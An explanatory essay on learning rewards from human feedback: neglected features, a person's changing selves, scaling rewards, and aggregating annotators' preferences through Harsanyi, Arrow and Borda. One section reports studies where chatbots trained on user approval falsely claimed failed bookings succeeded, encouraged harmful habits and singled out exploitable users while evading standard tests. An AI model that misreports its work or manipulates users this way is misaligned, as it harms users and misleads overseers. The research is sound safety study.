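Designers don't need ratings to learn that security vulnerabilities are bad. The method matters more for features that nobody has thought to list, but it is also hardest to apply to them because, as Lang and Forré acknowledge, there is no explicit list of the features people use. They show that an inexact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal representations may include the concepts people use. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it.

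### Detecting what people failed to teach

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in the teaching data. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

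To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature $i$ a weight $\theta_i$, for how much the person cares about it, and an attention level $\beta_i$, for how consistently the demonstrations take account of it. The chance of a demonstration $\tau$ depends on the two multiplied together:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the demonstration. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits equally well.

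Demonstrations can show which features a person was not paying attention to. If ten demonstrations all keep the cup within a few degrees of upright while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the angle and not the distance. One method compares the spread of each feature with its spread in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either optimises that feature or ignores it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

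In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible scores. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed people what it had learned so far. These changes are small. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers had told everyone beforehand that all four features mattered. So the study tested whether a correct explanation helps people teach, but it didn't test whether the robot can find the gaps in real people's teaching.

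*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses this detection method but requires less effort from the person. Instead of requesting new demonstrations, the robot shows people two movements and asks which they prefer. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected ones. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, which will usually compare movements that differ in a neglected feature.

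After five questions in simulation, the learned rewards scored 13.0% higher on average than rewards learned with the standard way of choosing questions, and 30.8% higher in the best case. With 12 human participants, the better starting assumptions and an explanation of what to attend to both improved the results, and each made the other more effective. The researchers again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. When the simulated robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

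Asking about one feature at a time has another drawback. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. People who attend only to the distance from the laptop don't show how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

### Which gaps leave a trace?

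A gap in the description may show up as inconsistent feedback. If the thermostat's description leaves out the sleeping baby, and the owner wants 70°F on some evenings and 75°F on others because of the baby, the learner can detect that the same described state leads to two different choices. The two ratings of apparently identical code are a similar clue. But the inconsistency could also arise because the owner is careless or moody, or because two people with different tastes use the thermostat. A learner that treats all inconsistency as noise will average the two choices and set the room to 72.5°F, which suits neither kind of evening.

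If the baby was asleep every evening in the data, the data contain no inconsistency to find. If the baby's presence was recorded, a designer can check which features never changed and collect more data. The test based on spread could make matters worse here, because a feature that stayed constant by accident may look like one that the person carefully controlled. If nobody recorded the baby's presence, the data look the same as they would if babies didn't matter.

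Training a policy can expose a gap that the feedback doesn't. The learned reward function had passed its tests, but anyone watching the spinning arm could see that it was wrong. This works only if the people watching can recognise the failure. The reviewer who missed the vulnerability in block D would probably miss it again in a finished program. If a heater leaks carbon monoxide and neither the owner nor the thermostat can detect it, the owner will keep approving of the warm room. Nobody can discover the gas by analysing those approvals, so somebody has to suspect it and install a detector.

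These methods also assume that the person's wants stay the same. Suppose Diana shows her trainer how she would like it to behave, sometimes when she is tired and sometimes when she is energised. The number of nudges would vary widely between her demonstrations, so a test based on spread could flag nudging as something she had neglected to teach. The trainer would then ask her about it, and her answer would depend on how tired she was at the time.

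## Can the evaluations of a person's different selves be weighed against each other?

If Diana's answer depends on how tired she is, the trainer could ask her both when she is tired and when she is energised, and compare how strongly she feels. A nudge that mildly annoys her tonight and delights her tomorrow would seem worth giving. This comparison treats her two answers as amounts of the same thing. Learned rewards are already numbers, so a designer can easily add tired Diana's −100 to energised Diana's 100, but we need a reason to think the sum means anything.

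### Eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different view of whose evaluation should count. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state and interacts with the system for three steps.

| Objective | How it judges the system's behaviour | Influence at every step | Do nothing | Advice for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
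| Real-time reward | The self present at each step scores that step | 100 | 30 | Influence |
| Final reward | The self present at the end scores every step | 300 | 30 | Influence |
| Initial reward | The self present at the start scores every step | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have been present without the system scores each step | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
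| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's selves develop | Forbidden | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The self present at each step scores that step, and the system ignores later steps | −100 on the first step | 10 on the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen by the designer, scores every step | −300 (natural) or 300 (influenced) | 30 (natural) or −300 (influenced) | Depends on the choice |
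| ParetoUD | Every self must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Natural Bob objects | Allowed | Do nothing |

A system that optimizes real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under five of the other rules it doesn't, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, and some of those rules do badly in other cases. If Bob already believes the theories when the system first meets him, a system using initial or myopic reward will keep showing him the videos. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot whose designers learn a user's reward function while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

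Another of their examples adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. As a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each further step −10. Under initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward, the assistant should make him a poet. It should leave him alone under real-time reward, the rule that did badly with Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious for many purposes.

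Designers already use rules like these, usually without choosing them explicitly. Under the same paper's interpretation, training a recommender system on clicks over a long period is close to using real-time reward, because people click according to how they feel at the time. Chatbot training is close to using final reward, because people compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have persuaded or flattered them. It also resembles using myopic reward if we treat each reply as a separate task. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, such as what counts as a step.

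### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to respect all of a person's selves. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every self finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this group that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy in the group is better for one self without being worse for another.

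ParetoUD can allow a system to act even when a person's selves disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, so no policy is best for both the cook and the teacher. But all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD lets the system encourage either career.

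Under the rule, each self compares its own total for a policy only with its own total for inaction. Because the rule never compares totals between selves, it ignores how much is at stake for each. If tired Diana rated a nudge at 9.99 and being left alone at 10, her objection would still block it, however much energised Diana stood to gain. The rule would also keep the chatbot silent with the man who has a treatable addiction, because he objects while he is using.

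Every self the person *could* become also has a veto, including selves the system does not plan to create. Suppose the system could manipulate Taylor into loving indecision. That possible Taylor would prefer inaction to either career, and the veto would prevent the system from helping the actual Taylor at all. Excluding the manipulated self would require a judgement about which selves are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

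### What choices tell us about one self

To do better than a veto, we would have to know how much each self gains or loses. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) explains a standard way to measure this for one self, which goes back to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. We give the person's worst outcome any number and their best outcome any higher number. For each outcome in between, we then find the gamble between best and worst that they consider exactly as good.

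Suppose energised Diana's best outcome is a run in the park and her worst is an evening on the couch. She thinks a short workout at home is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the run and a 40% chance of the couch. If we set the couch at 0 and the run at 1, the workout is worth 0.6. If we set them at −100 and 100, it is worth 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100 = 20. Both scales predict the same choices, so nothing Diana does can show that we picked the wrong unit or zero point.

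The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from how consistently someone chooses. These gaps allow us to compare how strongly two selves feel only if both selves are equally prone to error. Suppose careful Alice picks her favourite of two replies 73% of the time and contented Alice picks hers 95% of the time. The fitted gaps are about 1 and 2.9. Contented Alice may care almost three times as much, or careful Alice may be more distracted when she answers.

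### When a change of scale reverses the advice

Suppose we multiply conspiracist Bob's rewards by 0.1, so that he gives 10 to being shown the videos and −10 to being left alone. All his choices between gambles stay the same. Real-time reward, which used to favour influencing him in any task of three steps or more, now never does. Over $H$ steps, the totals are

$$\text{always influence: } -100 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 110, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 10H$$

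Influencing him at every step earns 110 less in total than doing nothing, however long the task lasts. Influencing him only some of the time can't beat doing nothing either, because doing nothing earns 10 at every step, which is now the most any step can earn.

The choice of zero point also affects the result. If we subtract 100 from both of conspiracist Bob's original rewards, he gives 0 to the videos and −200 to being left alone. The gap is still 200, so he prefers the videos as strongly as before. But influencing him throughout now yields a total reward of −100 over any number of steps, while doing nothing still yields $10H$, so maximizing real-time reward again means leaving him alone.

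Carroll and colleagues consider simpler cases, in which a person has two possible selves and can't return to the first. They prove that real-time reward favours influence in a long enough task if the changed self can receive a higher long-run average reward than is available without the change. Whether this condition holds in a particular case depends on how we scale the two selves' rewards.

Maximizing real-time reward can even violate a preference that both selves share. In another example from the same paper, a person's original self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both would like the system never to influence them. Yet over three steps, influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing earns 15. The system changes the person because the changed self gives higher numbers to everything.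 If we subtract 20 from each of that self's numbers, the same policy earns only 5.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the changed self is happier, and that this should count for something. That may be right, but the person's choices don't show it. Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's autonomy, since all of the person's selves want the system to do nothing.

### Which rules need a common scale

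We can find which of the eight rules have this problem by replacing each self's reward function $R_\theta$ with $a_\theta R_\theta + b_\theta$, where $a_\theta$ is any positive number and $b_\theta$ is any number. This gives each self a new unit and a new zero point. A rule needs a shared unit if changing the $a_\theta$ can change its advice, and a shared zero point if changing the $b_\theta$ can.

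For real-time reward, the new total is

$$\sum_t a_{\theta_t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \sum_\theta b_\theta\, n_\theta$$

where $n_\theta$ is the number of steps at which self $\theta$ is present. The system's behaviour affects $n_\theta$. If it can make Bob a conspiracist for more steps, then raising conspiracist Bob's zero point makes that more attractive. Real-time reward therefore needs both a shared unit and a shared zero. Final reward does too, because the system can affect which self is present at the end and so whose scale applies to the whole total.

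Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward require the selves' evaluations to share a unit, but not a zero point. Under natural shifts reward, the selves who would have existed anyway do the scoring. Constrained real-time reward prevents the system from changing how likely each self is to be present at each step. In both cases, moving one self's zero point adds the same expected amount to the score of every policy the system may use, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

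One of Pettigrew's cases can illustrate this. Fernando's pension scheme offers a binding arrangement to donate part of his pension to charity when he retires. He likes the idea now but knows that, whether or not he signs, he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working Fernando gives 4 to signing and 0 to declining, while retired Fernando gives 2 to signing and 5 to declining. The total is 4 + 2 = 6 for signing and 0 + 5 = 5 for declining. If we double retired Fernando's numbers, declining has the higher total, 10 to 8. If we instead add 100 to both of his numbers, signing still has the higher total, 106 to 105.

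The other four rules need neither a shared unit nor a shared zero, but the way each avoids them has a drawback. Initial and privileged reward use only one self's evaluations and ignore the other selves. Myopic reward lets the present self choose among the actions available now and ignores the future. ParetoUD compares each self's evaluations only with that self's other evaluations, and it lets any self block a change.

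### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew thinks the evaluations of a person's different selves can be measured on the same scale. He argues that strength of desire is a real quantity, and that our choices are evidence of it. The more strongly we want something, the more we hope for it, the more disappointed we are to lose it, and the more we will risk to get it. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi's example of someone who risks their life escaping a despotic government to go to university, which is good evidence that they value education highly. But this choice shows only how much they value education compared with other things, such as their safety. We still have to compare the strength of their desire with someone else's, or with their own thirty years later.

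Harsanyi's solution was to compare selves by imagining being each of them. We could ask natural Bob whether he would rather be himself, left alone, or conspiracist Bob, watching videos. If he could answer many such questions accurately, including questions about gambles, we could use his answers to put both selves on one scale. But Pettigrew notes that the cases that trouble us are often those in which the other self is hard to imagine, even if imagining it sounds easier than imagining being a stranger. He reports L. A. Paul's thesis in *Transformative Experience* that we can't put ourselves in the place of some possible future selves, such as the parents we might become, well enough to make these comparisons. Natural Bob's contempt for conspiracy theories may also distort his judgment of a conspiracy theorist's life.

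Another proposal sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Natural Bob then gives 0 to influence and 1 to inaction, and conspiracist Bob gives the reverse. Over $H$ steps, influencing Bob throughout earns $H - 1$ and doing nothing earns $H$, so maximizing real-time reward means leaving him alone. Now suppose we add a free holiday to the list of outcomes, although the system can't provide one. Natural Bob rates it 1,000 on his original scale, while conspiracist Bob likes it only as much as the videos. Because the holiday is now natural Bob's best outcome, his value for inaction falls to 0.1 on the new scale. Over two steps, influencing Bob now earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0.2, so adding an unavailable holiday has reversed the recommendation. Pettigrew rejects the proposal for this kind of reason, since thinking of something better doesn't make what we have worth less to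 us.

We could also look for things that a person values equally before and after the change. Pettigrew tests this on Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Police work would make her value conformity more. Even if she then says she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever, a complete outcome also includes her career, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she did before. At most, the gap between how much she values chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. That would give her old and new utility scales a common unit but not a common zero, and Aneri needs both because her decision affects which future self will exist.

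In his own solution, the "matching intervals solution", the later self compares *changes* in value with *gaps* in value. For example, Aneri might judge whether her liking for an outcome has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between that outcome and another. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the unit and the zero.

We can try this on Bob. Natural Bob rated the videos −100 and being left alone 10, a gap of 110. Suppose conspiracist Bob says that his rating of the videos has risen by that gap. On natural Bob's scale, he now rates them −100 + 110 = 10. Suppose he also says that his rating of being left alone has fallen by the gap he used to see between a good lunch and a bad one, which was 20 on the same scale. That rating is now 10 − 20 = −10. These are the rewards we got by multiplying by 0.1, so real-time reward would never influence him. If he said instead that his rating of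 the videos had risen by 200 and his rating of being left alone had fallen by 110, we would get back the original 100 and −100.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgements, and that may be true for a change like Aneri's. Bob's case is harder because he has to remember how strongly he once felt about views he now finds foolish. The system also needs his answers before it decides whether to influence him, and at that point he has not yet become a conspiracist. It could ask people who have already become conspiracists, but then it would have to compare different people as well as different selves.

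### How much weight each self should get

Even if the values of different selves can be measured on a common scale, we have to decide how much each self counts. Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that when deciding whether to adopt a child, he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

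In one version of Aneri's decision, her present self values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values stay as they are. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on her present self and ignore her past. She should join the police if

$$3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) > 5$$

which holds when $\alpha$ is below 5/7, or about 0.71. If her later self's value were only 4 on the common scale, no weight would make police work the better choice.

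Over three steps, natural Bob scores constant influence at −300 and conspiracist Bob scores it at 300. If the system does nothing, only natural Bob will exist, and he scores inaction at 30. With weight $w$ on natural Bob and $1-w$ on conspiracist Bob, the rule favours influence when $-300w + 300(1-w) > 30$, which means $w < 0.45$. The same threshold applies to Diana. To leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, we would have to give natural Bob more than 45% of the weight and tired Diana less than 45%, but nothing in the rewards justifies this difference.

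Parfit held that we may reasonably care less about a future self if our psychological connections to it are weaker. This could be a reason to discount conspiracist Bob, whose outlook is alien to natural Bob, and to give more weight to energised Diana, who is recognisably the same woman after some exercise. But it would also be a reason to discount the recovered self of a man whose addiction had taken over his life. He might have few connections left to that self, and many people would think that this made helping him more important.

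We can't always avoid choosing weights by letting the self who lives with the outcome judge it. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the case of someone who will prefer to be single if they marry and to be married if they stay single, so the self who lives with either choice will prefer the other.

He also argues that we risk incoherence if we accept two natural ideas together, that our preferences determine what is *better* for us and that our desires determine what is *good* for us. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if you marry, you will rate marriage 5 and single life 6, and if you stay single, you will rate marriage −5 and single life −6. Once you are married, single life is better for you because you prefer it. But your marriage is good for you because you want it, and single life would be bad for you because you would dislike it if you were single. Something good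 must be better than something bad, so marriage is also better for you than single life. The contradiction depends on where zero lies, because zero separates what you want from what you would rather avoid.

### Would a common scale separate Bob from Diana?

Carroll and colleagues think that situations like Bob's and Diana's are especially likely to produce the same rewards if we don't assume that different selves are comparable. Putting the rewards of each person's selves on a common scale lets us compare them, but doesn't by itself make Bob's rewards differ from Diana's. If the rewards still match on that scale, a rule that uses only the formal description must treat the two cases alike.

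Suppose instead that the common scale shows that tired Diana minds a nudge much less than natural Bob minds conspiracy theories, so that her −100 becomes −5. In a two-step task, real-time reward now gets both cases right. Nudging Diana earns −5 + 100 = 95 against 20 for leaving her alone, while influencing Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0 against 20. But in tasks of three or more steps, maximizing it means influencing both. Real-time reward would protect Bob in a task of $H$ steps only if natural Bob rated influence below $100 - 90H$, which is −170 for three steps and −8,900 for a hundred.

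Carroll and colleagues argue that having natural Bob object more strongly when more of his life is at stake would amount to strategic voting. If natural Bob may lower his rating to block the influence, conspiracist Bob may raise his to secure it, and each can keep adjusting his rating to outweigh the other's without end. Requiring both to report honestly would prevent this, but natural Bob's honest rating might not be low enough to protect him.

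A common scale would separate the cases correctly if conspiracist Bob were lukewarm about the videos and energised Diana loved her workouts. With 10 and −10 for him and 100 and −100 for her, real-time reward never influences Bob, and it nudges Diana in any task of three steps or more. But people can be passionate about conspiracy theories and only mildly pleased with exercise. If we swap those numbers, the rule turns Bob into a conspiracist and doesn't get Diana to exercise. The rule would still be following the strength of their feelings correctly, but most of us want the system to leave Bob alone for a different reason.

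The cases might also differ in ways that no measure of strength captures. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that preference change raises questions about autonomy as well as rational choice, and that philosophers have hardly considered them. Someone could agree that conspiracist Bob would be much happier and still object that the system had no right to make him so.

Diana's later approval doesn't settle the matter either. A common test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that a nudge may change someone's values and so produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Pettigrew looks for a replacement test based on his weighted average. Such a test would stop the later self from deciding alone, but the result would depend on how much weight the designer gave each self.

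### What people approve of now and what they endorse later

The numbers so far have been invented, but there is some evidence about what happens when developers train systems on people's approval in the moment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments with Pedro and other simulated users that Carroll described in his talk. Other language models played the users, and after each round of conversations the researchers retrained a small chatbot model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

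In one setting, a user asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users described harmful temptations, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

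The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting easy to exploit. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. Adding safety data to training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but not in others, and sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem.

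The traveller with no ticket would surely withdraw the thumbs-up at the airport. But Williams and colleagues didn't simulate that later judgement, and they designed the vulnerable users to be gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In one setting, which they describe as unrealistic, users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience. The experiments show that training can exploit faulty approval when it exists, but not how common such approval is among real users.

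*Who's in Charge?*, by four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe risks were rare, and even the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

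The researchers found about 50 cases in which people had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written or coached them on. They often regretted it, sometimes immediately, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

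We can't tell from the study how often people withdraw their approval, because the researchers saw only single conversations and missed any regret that came later or that users kept to themselves. They also didn't match individual thumbs-up ratings with later regrets. They suggest that the high ratings may reflect a conflict between what people like in the short term and what is good for them, or a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

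Asking again later would have corrected the training signal for the people who regretted their messages, but it would have confirmed the signal for most of those who had adopted the distorted beliefs. The latter resemble conspiracist Bob, and final reward would count what happened to them as a success.

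## Can the rewards of different people be put on one scale?

Developers train chatbots on feedback from many people, who often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of replies. Annotators favoured opposite replies in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly. Most of these disagreements came from differences in taste or from vague prompts, and few from mistakes. Yet the reward models in the study favoured one reply about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed.

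Even if each annotator had one consistent set of preferences, a developer who fits a single reward function to everyone's feedback would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### What we might compare between people

Suppose Mara and Tom share a flat with one thermostat, and they value two settings as follows:

| | 68° | 74° |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 5 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 |

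If we add up their values, 68° is better, with a total of 10 against 9. If we maximize the value for the worse-off person, 74° is better, because the lowest value is 4 instead of 2.

If we double Tom's numbers, the sum is higher at 74°, by 13 to 12. If we instead add 10 to both of his original numbers, the sum is still higher at 68°, but the rule of helping the worse-off person now also picks 68°, because that person is now Mara. Tom would make the same choices under all three sets of numbers, so we can't tell from watching him which set to use.

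The economist Amartya Sen classified rules for collective decisions by what they require us to compare between people:

| What we can compare | Changes to the numbers that make no difference | What a rule can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person's numbers show only an order | Any change that keeps each person's order | Each person's ranking |
| Nothing, but each person's own gaps are meaningful | A new unit and zero point for each person | Each person's ranking and the relative sizes of their own gaps |
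| Units | One new unit for everybody, and a new zero point for each person | Total gains and losses |
| Levels | One order-preserving change, the same for everybody | Who is worse off |
| Units and levels | One new unit and zero point for everybody | Both totals and who is worse off |

The choice of row determines which moral views a designer can put into practice. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen points out that a theory without any comparisons between people can't reach interesting conclusions about inequality. Even in the last row, feasible rules that use both units and levels must ignore a range of questions about distribution, according to *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006).

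### Why measuring strength of preference doesn't escape Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him. His famous theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. As the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* explains, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

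- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on what people think of those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Tom's choices between gambles can show how large one gap between his numbers is compared with another, so the numbers contain more than a ranking. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with this extra information if we can't compare the numbers between people.

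Tom's rewards of 2 for 68° and 4 for 74° show why. He has his own unit and zero point, so we can subtract 2 and multiply by 50, which gives 0 and 100. A rule that satisfies the second row of the table must give the same result with either pair. We could turn his 2 and 4 into any other two numbers in the same order, so the rule can use only the fact that he prefers 74°. We could measure the strength of his preference only by comparison with a third temperature, which the third condition doesn't allow the rule to use. The rule therefore has only rankings to work with, so Arrow's theorem applies.

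A common unit removes the obstacle. Adding up everyone's values then meets all four conditions, but somebody has to supply the unit.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave what looks like a way to derive the sum. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles follow the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody in it is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

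$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + c$$

We assume that the value of a gamble, for each person and for society, is the average of the values of its outcomes. We also assume that society's value can't change unless somebody's does. Society's value must then be a weighted sum of individual values. If society must also prefer one option to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

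The theorem doesn't determine the weights. For Mara and Tom, the weighted sum is higher at 68° if $3w_{\text{Mara}} > 2w_{\text{Tom}}$, that is, if Tom's weight is less than one and a half times Mara's. Doubling Tom's utilities and halving his weight gives exactly the same rule, so the seemingly fair choice of equal weights means nothing until we have put both people's utilities in the same unit.

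### Seventy mild preferences and thirty strong ones

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons never has to choose a unit of reward explicitly, because the Bradley-Terry model sets one by converting a difference in reward into the probability of choosing one option over another.

Suppose 70% of annotators value reply $x$ over reply $y$ by 1, and the other 30% value $y$ over $x$ by 5. If each person chooses as the model assumes, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks $x$ is

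$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{5}} \approx 0.512 + 0.002 = 0.514$$

A single reward function fitted to these choices gives $x$ about 0.055 more reward than $y$, so a system trained to maximise it learns to produce $x$. But the average difference in people's rewards between $x$ and $y$ is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so $y$ has the higher total reward across people.

Strengthening the minority's preference barely helps. If they valued $y$ over $x$ by 5,000, the chance of $x$ would still be about 0.512, because people who already pick $y$ more than 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often to show that they care more.

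As with Alice's two selves, the unit of reward in this calculation depends on how consistently people choose. The chance that a person picks $y$ depends only on the reward gap divided by a noise scale, which measures how much their judgements vary. An annotator with a gap of 5 and a noise scale of 1 picks $y$ 99.3% of the time, and so does one with a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 0.2, who has much less at stake but whose judgements vary less. If all of the 30% were like the second annotator, the data would be the same, but the average value of $x$ over $y$ would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which favours $x$.

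These two populations raise the same difficulty as Bob and Diana. They produce identical feedback and learned rewards, but maximising total value requires choosing $y$ for one and $x$ for the other.

Researchers usually remove the noise scale before this becomes visible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the constants for variation can be absorbed into the utility values. They describe the model as assuming that each reply has one true value and that annotators differ only through random biases. That assumption may be reasonable when people judge whether a sum is correct, but in our example it would imply that the 30% are making an error.

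Giving everyone the same noise scale doesn't solve the problem either. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that even with two annotators, two replies and unlimited data, no algorithm that sees only pooled choices can always recover the average reward, and the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the annotators choose $x$ over $y$ 40% of the time. Both might favour $y$ by about 0.4, or one might favour $x$ by about 1.4 while the other favours $y$ by 100, in which case the average reward favours $y$ by about 49.

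### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's inputs. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a passing error of judgement, and which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following.

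When a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to data with hidden context, the learned rewards provably rank replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of replies comes up equally often, and a learner that can give each reply any reward.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the actual one:

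$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

Here $z$ is a reply drawn at random. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the reply with the higher average win rate has the higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if people choose without error, a reply's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings. Each person's scale then runs from their worst reply to their best, and the gap between two replies depends on how many others that person ranks between them. Using these scales compares rewards between people, but nobody chose the comparison, and there is little reason to think it tracks what they stand to gain or lose.

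Hidden context does no harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, because the learned order then matches the order of average utilities. Ordinary carelessness may add this kind of variation. The 70–30 example doesn't meet this condition because its departures from the average are lopsided.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a more realistic lopsided case, a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but may deprive poorer students of the chance to go to college. If 80% of customers are rich, mentioning the grant does more good than harm in total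 whenever it helps each poor student more than four times as much as it inconveniences each rich one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may be the ones a designer should least accommodate.

### How a copied reply can change the winner

The Borda count avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it does not meet his third condition: its ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies are in the dataset.

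Suppose 60% of people like reply A best and the other 40% like it least, while 75% of each group prefer B to C. The table shows how often each reply wins, and what happens when we add a close paraphrase of C that people judge the same way as C.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Borda count with the copy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
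| B | 40% | – | 75% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| C | 40% | 25% | – | 32.5% | 38.3% |

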